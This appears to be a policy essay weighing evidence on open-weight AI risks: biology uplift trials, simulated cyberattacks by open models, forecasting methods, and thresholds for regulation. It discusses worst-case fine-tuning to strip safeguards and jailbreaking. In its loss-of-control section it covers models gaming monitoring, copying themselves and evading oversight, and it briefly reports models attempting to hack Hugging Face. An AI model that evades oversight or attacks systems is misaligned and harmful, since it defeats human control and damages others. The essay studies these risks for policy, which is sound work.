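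The ratings here use the IPCC's scale of confidence. High confidence means that several sound tests agree. Medium means that the evidence is sound but leaves an important gap, and low means that it is indirect or inconclusive. Very low means that nobody has measured the thing at all. (The top level, very high, applies to nothing below.)

### Biology questions on a screen

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on test questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

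That score measures the model alone, and a person who uses the model may do much worse. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much better novices do with AI than without it, which is called "uplift". They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them computer-based tasks from eight collections. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using AI models and using only the web. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task under one condition. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87.

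Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had taken. This may be partly because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time. Participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found test questions posted online, but these weaknesses seem too small to account for a fourfold difference. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so people with more practice might get better results from the same models.

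### A trial at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work, such as growing cells, which is harder than knowing the method. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

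Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the web. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that does not cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

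The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the web group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the web group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Most of the other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the web group, and AI users succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the five tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The researchers added this analysis after seeing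 how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

The transcripts show some of what went wrong. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

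*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which researchers asked employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a particular peptide. Hong and colleagues describe previous bench studies, including this pilot, as rare and either very small or short, so this section relies mainly on the 2026 trial.

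### What the trial could have missed

"No significant difference" means that chance could easily have produced the gap between the groups, not that AI had no effect. Only nine people completed the main sequence, and with so few successes a real effect can go undetected. If the web group's 6.6% success rate is about right, the upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to a rate of about 17% with AI.

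Hong and colleagues calculated how likely the trial was to detect effects of different sizes. They expressed these as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Converted into success rates, their figures are:

| Success rate without AI | True success rate with AI | Odds ratio | Chance of detecting the effect | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
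| 6.6% | 12.3% | 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 6.6% | 17.4% | 3 | 73% | 27% |

So if AI had nearly doubled the share of novices who completed the sequence, the trial would probably have missed it. Suppose a regulator initially thought it equally likely that AI has no effect and that it doubles the odds of success. A non-significant result is at least 95% likely if AI has no effect and 64% likely if it doubles the odds. A regulator who learned only that the result was not significant should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The AI group actually had one fewer success, which would lower the probability somewhat further.

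The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as they had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial is still useful evidence against a very large effect, because a fivefold increase in success is far outside the interval. So mid-2025 models probably did not turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. The result is harder to use in a rule that requires a minimum level of confidence. The pooled estimate falls just short of 90% confidence that AI helps novices at all, so a law that required this before restricting a model would block the restriction. A law that instead required 90% confidence that AI does not help novices before a model's release would block the release by a much wider margin. The data are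 consistent with Brooks's claim that the advantages are negligible, but also with a substantial advantage.

The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could have made AI look more or less dangerous. The researchers simplified the DNA task and supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But they counted anyone still making progress after eight weeks as a failure, while an attacker could keep going. They also excluded trained biologists, who are better at spotting wrong answers and asking good follow-up questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

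James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that testers should specify the attacker before they start, including their skills, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A trial with undergraduates has almost no bearing on that question. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Krueger's claim goes slightly too far, since Hong's trial did put an upper limit on the help that certain models gave to certain people, though that limit doesn't extend to other people or later models.

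### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

The volunteers in Hong's trial used closed models. OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss shows how their results might apply to open ones. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make the model dangerous before its release in August 2025, because a determined attacker could do the same once the weights were public. They aimed to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible at hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

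On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one measure and scored lower on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model with web browsing. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and OpenAI published the weights.

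OpenAI was judging its own product, but it made gpt-oss look worse than it was relative to other open models by not giving them the same hostile training. Those models could have become more dangerous than their scores suggested. The result could also have been too reassuring because the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work. Someone with better data might make the model more dangerous than OpenAI did.

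The volunteers in Hong's trial had o3 among their models. If the modified gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o3, anyone could have downloaded roughly the same kind of help by the time the trial ended. Nobody gave the volunteers gpt-oss, so this is an inference from two separate studies, but it makes the trial harder to dismiss as irrelevant to open weights.

Developers of newer open models are not necessarily more careful. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models.

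### Ratings for biology

Confidence is high that leading open models can answer many expert-level biology questions. Different groups have found this in their tests, and the modified gpt-oss nearly matched o3 more than a year ago.

This probably helps a novice a little in doing the work itself. Confidence in that judgement is medium for mid-2025 models, because Hong's trial was careful but could not distinguish modest help from none. Confidence is low for current models, because the evidence comes from earlier ones, and very low for trained biologists, because the trial did not include them.

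Confidence is also very low in any estimate of how often harm would follow. Someone who had produced a dangerous virus would still have to keep the work secret, make enough of the virus and spread it, and none of these studies measured those steps.

### Cyber tests of open-weight models

Cyber misuse is easier to test than biological misuse. Researchers can let a model attack a copy of real software and see whether the attack works, without recruiting volunteers or waiting for cells to grow.

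In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 and other models 41 recent security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites, and asked them to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it for 20 flaws on average, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Kimi K3 did make more partial progress than GLM-5.2, scoring 32% overall against 24%.

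In the institutes' simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find.

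The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models but produced no verified solution on the company's harder set of challenges.

These results were soon out of date. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a new group of simulated networks. Martin (2026) gives the figures in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither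 broke into the hardest network, although two closed OpenAI models had done so.

"Comparable" has the same weakness here as "no significant difference" in the biology trial. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds in two could have a rate from about 3% to 56%, so either model might be considerably better than the other. But three complete attacks are enough to prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry one out, because showing that a model can do something takes far less data than showing that two models are equally good at it.

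A success rate of one in ten may also be enough for an attacker, because 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. The attempts are also cheap. Martin reports a cost of about $42 for each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, AISI estimated that a full-length run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two older Claude models. Wallace and colleagues point out that repeated attempts are practical when attackers can examine software in private, but that on a live network each failure may alert the defenders.

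### Attacks in the real world

Documented cases of misuse are better evidence that attackers find AI useful than simulations are, but the cases are harder to interpret, particularly for questions about open weights.

Most of the public evidence comes from companies that run closed models. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. In July 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's closed models had tried to hack into the hosting site Hugging Face, which used open-weight models in its defence and fended them off with some effort. It is a single episode, but it supports the argument in the July open letter that defenders need capable models they can run themselves.

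There is less evidence about attacks using open-weight models. The clearest possible example is the automated attack on Taiwan's government, but the open-source agents it used may have run on a closed model.

The small number of known cases involving open models is weak evidence that attackers avoid them, because developers cannot monitor downloaded copies. If criminals moved from closed to open models, documented cases could fall while attacks rose.

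Incident reports also don't show what the attackers could have done without AI. A cyber version of Hong's trial would have similar teams of hackers attack the same defended network, with only some of the teams given an open model.

### Ratings for cyber

Confidence is high that the best open models can attack weakly defended networks, because testers have watched them do it. These tests provide little evidence about attacks on well-defended networks, a limitation AISI also notes.

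The ability likely helps some real attackers. Attackers already use AI tools, and open models are cheap and rarely refuse requests. Confidence is only medium because nobody has measured how much attackers gain, and the best-documented cases involve closed models.

Open-weight models probably lead to some harm from cyberattacks, but any estimate of how much deserves little confidence. The same models can find and fix the flaws that attackers exploit, and nobody has measured the net effect. Evidence that a model can break into a small office network is also a poor basis for predicting whether someone will use it to shut down a country's hospitals.

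### How quickly the results age

Hong's trial ran for eight weeks, and its models were out of date before it ended. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the last session, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before it. The results appeared in February 2026. By December 2026, the models that participants used for most of the trial were at least 16 months old.

Cyber results can become outdated even faster. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that no model they tested, including o3, could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Eleven months later, an open model completed a 32-step attack on a different simulated network. About five months after the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos 5, anyone in the world could download a model that performed similarly on AISI's tests.

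Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so if a test a year ago found that only the best closed models could do something, open models can probably do it now. If the test found that no model could do it, the result should carry little weight until somebody repeats the test.

Biology is harder to judge because nobody has measured the lag as carefully, and better answers from a model don't necessarily improve anyone's laboratory skills. But the way people use the models is also changing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can do some biological design work on their own, whereas the volunteers in 2025 mostly had to ask questions and interpret the answers. These agents could remove some of the difficulties that held novices back, although someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

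Reassuring results go out of date sooner than alarming ones, because a model's failure at a harmful task last year is weak evidence about this year's models, while an open model that succeeded is still available to anyone who downloaded it. Alarming results can also go out of date when defenders patch the software or sellers tighten their checks. A regulator who gives old and new studies equal weight will tend to underestimate what open models can do.

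### The evidence by domain

The likelihood terms in this table are the IPCC's, and the ratings are for December 2026.

| Domain | Best evidence | Likelihood | Confidence | What would raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: ability | o3's virology score; modified gpt-oss close to o3 (Wallace and colleagues) | Very likely that leading open models can answer many expert-level questions | High | Independent tests of the newest open models without their safeguards |
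| Biology: help to novices | Trial with 153 novices (Hong and colleagues) | Likely that current models give some help in the laboratory | Low | A trial about six times as large, or a longer one, with a current open model |
| Biology: harm | No direct measurement | No sound basis for a figure | Very low | Records of attempted attacks; tests of whether sellers stop suspicious orders |
| Cyber: ability | Complete attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Very likely that the best open models can attack small, weakly defended networks | High | More attempts, on networks with active defenders |
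| Cyber: help to attackers | Reports of attackers using AI tools (Bengio and colleagues); low cost per attack | Likely that open models help some attackers | Medium | A trial of hackers with and without an open model |
| Cyber: harm | A few incidents, mostly with closed models or with the model unclear | Likely that some harm follows; no sound basis for a figure on catastrophe | Low | Incident reports that identify the model and estimate what attackers could have done without it |

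## Forecasts and scenarios: what unmeasured risks can support

Nobody has measured how often help from an AI model would lead to an epidemic, and nobody could run the experiment, so every figure for that probability is a forecast. Brooks would not let low-confidence forecasts justify restrictions on open models. But some forecasts are little more than polls of opinion, while others state each assumption so that critics can test it.

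### How forecasters arrive at a number

The simplest way to forecast an unmeasured risk is to ask experts. In a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, as Righetti recounts in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). Such a survey gives a typical answer but not the reasons behind it.

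Structured forecasting adds rules and rewards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, they also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

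A causal model divides the path to a disaster into steps and estimates each one. Scenario writers describe one possible path in detail, often without giving a probability.

The wording of a question can change what a forecast means. In LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" best described events. It first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist could answer 23% while being sure that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

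People often call a forecast "speculative" simply to dismiss it, when it would be more useful to say what the forecast lacks. It may lack past frequencies, a tested model of the causes, or a complete list of what could happen. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives asteroid impacts as an example of a catastrophe whose probability scientists can estimate, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, even if they don't know how often the drug will cause it.

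| Harm | Past frequencies | Tested model | List of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver damage from a new drug | Available from clinical trials | Yes | Well known |
| Asteroid impact | Thousands of small impacts | Yes | Mostly known |
| Epidemic from an AI-assisted attack | Very few comparable attacks | Some steps tested | Main routes known |
| Loss of control of an AI system | None on a catastrophic scale | No | Incomplete |

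Both AI forecasts are speculative, but a regulator has much more to check in the one about epidemics.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The largest study of expert opinion on this danger is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how various advances in AI would change that chance.

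| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase the experts expected from AI. They include protection against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into answering forbidden requests), a legal duty on sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, and a requirement that frontier models have closed weights. The 0.4% forecast is for all of these measures combined, so it does not show how much closing the weights would achieve. If screening accounted for most of the reduction, a government could get most of the benefit without restricting open models.

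The forecasts also seem inconsistent. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus would be a far greater change than a high score on a written test, yet the median expert thought the high score implied slightly more risk (1.5% versus 1.25%). The difference may be noise in a small group, but it is still a reason to treat the figures as rough indications that the risk would rise severalfold, and not to base a rule on the difference between them.

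A conditional forecast is not an estimate of cause and effect. An expert who learns that AI has matched the best virologists may also conclude that AI is advancing faster than expected in other ways, and raise the forecast for that reason.

### A causal model of a lone attacker

Righetti estimated a narrower risk, that of one person or a very small group engineering a virus and starting an epidemic. The model has six parts:

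1. how many people there are with each level of scientific training;
2. what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
3. what share of those would fail because somebody caught or stopped them;
4. what share would try in a given year;
5. how likely an attack would be to grow into an epidemic;
6. how many people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year without further help from AI. The estimate rises to about 1% if AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The 90% ranges are very wide: 0.02% to 1.4% without the help and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central estimates, 0.1% without the help and 0.6% with it.

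Critics can challenge each part of this model separately, which they can't do with a bare survey answer. Laboratory trials can test the second part, and Hong's trial found no such increase with mid-2025 models. The fourth part is much harder to check. Righetti assumed that about 0.3 in every million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try in a given year, and fewer per million in the other groups. No test of an AI model can improve those estimates, and if the true rates are ten times lower, the risk is about ten times lower.

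How an analyst combines uncertain steps also matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 100%. The probability of the catastrophe could then be 0.01%, 1% or 100%, with a median of 1% and a mean of about 25%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warned that "means are misleading" in such cases. He put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but preferred to report that it was more likely than not to be below 3%. His presentation better describes the world we probably live in, but a regulator estimating expected deaths still needs the mean, even if most of it comes from a few alarming possibilities.

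### How accurate the forecasters were

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical help, overestimating it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong's trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three central tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, while the superforecasters' median was 16%. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain, but nearly everyone who got the direction wrong had expected AI to be more useful than it was.

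These errors suggest forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how much a capable model would help a beginner with lab work. Their forecasts of an epidemic depend on both judgements, and the two errors may not cancel out.

The same survey allows a check on the 1.5% forecast. AI had already met the virology condition when Parry and colleagues asked their panel about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident. The median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. This was a different panel, so individual experts may not have changed their minds, but its median did not show the fivefold increase that the earlier experts had predicted if AI met the condition. After learning the results of Hong's trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised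 them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Forecasters' records on other AI questions are mixed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, describes forecasts for 2025 that were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

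### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check. They object to governments basing policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI, and restrictions on open models are one of their main examples. They argue that a policymaker who asks people to give up something valuable owes them a justification beyond a forecaster's hunch.

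They consider how a forecaster might supply one. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Some people have compared it to the extinction of animal species or to the industrial revolution, but neither comparison helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. A good theory could make up for the lack of cases, as physics does for large asteroids, but no such theory exists for technological progress and politics.

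Without measurements, forecasts rest on personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of them gave probabilities between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot show which forecasters to believe about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better.

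That number applies only if the forecasters answer different questions. About 100,000 would be enough if they answered the same ones, and roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. People who forecast laboratory accidents or large cyberattacks could therefore build a useful record. Nobody has 1,000 questions about events that resemble human extinction, so the objection still holds for the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

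They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, and some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set those aside because, they argue, advocates of restriction must justify limiting people's freedom. That argument is about the burden of proof, and it would not help a regulator who only wanted the best estimate.

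### What the replies establish

One reply is that governments already act on expert judgement about rare disasters. Righetti cites risk assessments of bombs on aircraft, nuclear terrorism and dangerous virus research, and compares the results of the bioterrorism model with the categories in Britain's National Risk Register. These examples show that governments plan for some dangers without knowing their frequency, but not that the estimates they use are reliable. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. Most of these dangers also have some precedent, since terrorists have bombed aircraft and viruses have caused pandemics. The reply is therefore stronger for AI-assisted attacks than for extinction.

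Another reply is that a government's decision can imply a probability even if the government refuses to estimate one. Suppose a restriction would cause harm equivalent to 1,000 deaths and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise kill 10 million people with some unknown probability. A government that counts expected deaths and rejects the restriction is acting as if that probability were below 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government is not counting expected deaths, because it also needs a reason that citizens can accept. But they make a comparative forecast themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could know this if the probabilities were so unreliable. They had promised to give the argument in a later essay, but they would have no past cases or tested theory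 to support it either.

Disagreement among forecasters also shows how unsettled the question is. After months of debate, the middle half of AI experts still gave estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of nearly 50. The evidence does not settle which is right, so a policy that makes sense only at one end of that range is a gamble. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A government that consulted a single confident adviser would miss much of this. However, disagreement cannot show which estimate is right, and it may reflect different views of the world more than different readings of the evidence.

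I think the objection shows that an extinction probability is not sufficient grounds for a restriction. It is much weaker against a causal model whose parts people can test.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Nobody can estimate the probability of something they have not thought of. Surveys and causal models do not solve this problem, but scenario writing addresses it. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those they have not imagined. They propose "dark speculation" as a way to imagine catastrophes in the last group before they happen.

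Carpenter and colleagues propose estimating AI risk through repeated rounds of invented scenarios, an idea they took from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. For AI, one team would write a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters, who estimate risks for insurers, would judge how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency would add the result to its estimate of total risk, publish it and order another scenario.

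If an analyst who does not write scenarios has a probability π of noticing a type of disaster anyway, the average error in the estimate of its annual loss is:

error = (π − 1) × frequency × average damage

Suppose a disaster would happen once in 1,000 years and kill a million people, an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing it would underestimate the loss by 800 deaths a year on average.

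Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters is meant to limit exaggeration. Writers have an incentive to make a scenario frightening, but an underwriter can agree that it would be terrible and still judge it nearly impossible. A detailed scenario also shows where people could interrupt it, which is useful even if they disagree about its probability.

The method cannot supply missing evidence. Carpenter and colleagues concede that there is "no reality check" when no disaster has happened. Their calculations assume that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero. If underwriters share a bias, more rounds will only make them more confident in their biased estimates. The Treasury exercise is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because it mainly asks insurers how much an attack would cost. The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate, and estimates of AI risk differ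 most on frequency.

Scenarios have other limits. Attackers might learn from them, and writers may keep returning to familiar or dramatic stories and will fail to imagine some disasters. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators not to adopt the most restrictive response just because an exercise produced a horrific result.

### Loss of control of an open-weight model

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) argued that people mostly describe catastrophic AI risks vaguely, without the steps that lead from today's systems to disaster. Chin mapped such steps for both sudden and gradual loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Researchers can test these steps, but the map does not show how likely each one is.

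Some writers on AI safety consider loss of control of open models a grave global risk. Most research on controlling AI assumes a developer who wants to keep control and takes basic precautions, but someone who downloads a model can run it without any. They could also train it to do things it could not do when its developer tested it. If it escaped, the damage might spread beyond the country that allowed its release. Others reply that closed models are more capable, so their developers will probably face the problem first, and that well-controlled closed models could help contain an open one.

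Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework for open models because they found "no substantial evidence" that open release makes the risk worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, and they still list it among their red lines.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because loss of control could be a grave risk even if publishing the weights added little to it. The relevant risk for a rule about open weights is the marginal risk, meaning the amount that publication adds.

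However, Tse and colleagues describe several ways openness might add to the risk. They report that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. They add that flaws in a popular open model, including an ability to game monitoring, can spread to many products, where the model's developer cannot force a fix. Any of these could make a loss of control more likely or harder to reverse. The lack of evidence may therefore mean only that few people have looked for it.

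How much openness matters depends partly on what causes the failure. Suppose 1,000 organisations run an open model, and each has an independent 0.01% chance a year of losing control of it through carelessness. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.5%. Now suppose instead that control fails only if the weights contain a hidden flaw, and that the chance of such a flaw is 0.01%. All the copies are then safe or unsafe together, and the chance of a failure is at most 0.01% however many organisations run the model. (The developer of a closed model could still switch off the copies under its control once it noticed the flaw.)

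Researchers could find out which picture is closer to the truth by measuring whether ordinary fine-tuning makes models more likely to evade oversight, whether a model can copy itself to another computer and keep running, and how closely people monitor the open models they use. These measurements would show whether openness affects the risk of catastrophe, but not how probable a catastrophe is.

### What forecasts can justify

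Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. A reader made the fair point that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Research, incident reporting and pre-release testing meet both conditions if they are reasonably cheap. The kind of help described above would raise expected deaths from about 150 a year to about 1,200 at the low end of Righetti's ranges. Even then, a trial that costs a few million dollars could be worth running, and it would also improve the forecast.

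A forecast can support a stronger restriction if the restriction takes effect only when a measurement triggers it. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a proposal by the AI policy researcher Holden Karnofsky for "if-then" commitments, under which a developer agrees in advance to act if a model shows a dangerous ability. A law could work the same way, for example by delaying an open release if the model enabled an extra 10% of science graduates in a trial to make a virus as complex as influenza. Regulators would use the forecast to justify the 10% threshold and the trial to check whether the model had reached it.

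Whether Brooks's threshold would allow such a law depends on what the confidence requirement covers. Regulators could be highly confident in the trial's result and still have little confidence in any estimate of how many epidemics would follow. The law could meet a requirement that covers only the trial's result, but no experiment could satisfy one that covers every step up to the epidemic, because nobody can test how many people would attempt an attack.

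Loss of control has no comparable trigger for open models, because researchers have not shown what result would mean that publishing the weights made the danger substantially worse. Forecasts of this risk currently support research into that question and red lines that apply to open and closed models alike. They do not support a permanent ban on open weights, which would require forecasts showing that openness is the problem, because most of them are about AI in general.

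## Where to set the bar: the cost of each error and the value of waiting

A law that restricts a release once the evidence reaches a certain level needs a reason for that level. The natural basis is how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A wrongful restriction loses the benefits of a model that would have done no serious added harm, and a wrongful release allows serious harm.

### The break-even probability

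Suppose a model has a probability p of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would add harm worth L. A restriction would prevent a share e of that harm and would cost B, which covers everything people lose by not having the weights. If the regulator permits the release, the expected loss is p × L. If the regulator restricts it, the loss is B plus the harm that happens anyway, p × (1 − e) × L. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

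p × e × L > B

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the probability at which the two choices cost the same:

p* = B / (e × L)

With invented figures of $10 billion for B, $1 trillion for L and 30% for e, the break-even probability is 3.3%. If the restriction prevented only 5% of the harm instead of 30%, the break-even probability would be 20%.

The first figure is low because the preventable harm, $300 billion, is 30 times the cost of the restriction. Criminal courts require near certainty of guilt because they weigh the errors the other way, treating the conviction of an innocent person as much worse than the acquittal of a guilty one. A regulator who demanded a 90% probability of danger before spending $10 billion on a restriction would be acting as if the restriction could prevent only about $11 billion of harm.

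Brooks's threshold also needs a probability for the government to be confident about, and p* is the obvious candidate. It varies a great deal between restrictions, as these invented figures show for a possible loss of $1 trillion:

| Restriction | Cost (B) | Share of harm prevented (e) | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish test results | $0.1bn | 2% | 0.5% |
| Three-month delay | $1bn | 10% | 1% |
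| Ban, with no equivalent model expected | $10bn | 30% | 3.3% |
| Ban, with an equivalent foreign model expected soon | $10bn | 5% | 20% |

Suppose a law set the bar at 5% for all four. At a probability of 2%, it would forbid the delay, even though the delay would cost $1 billion and prevent $2 billion of expected harm. At 10%, it would allow the last ban, even though that ban would cost $10 billion and prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Raising or lowering the bar would correct one of these mistakes and make the other worse.

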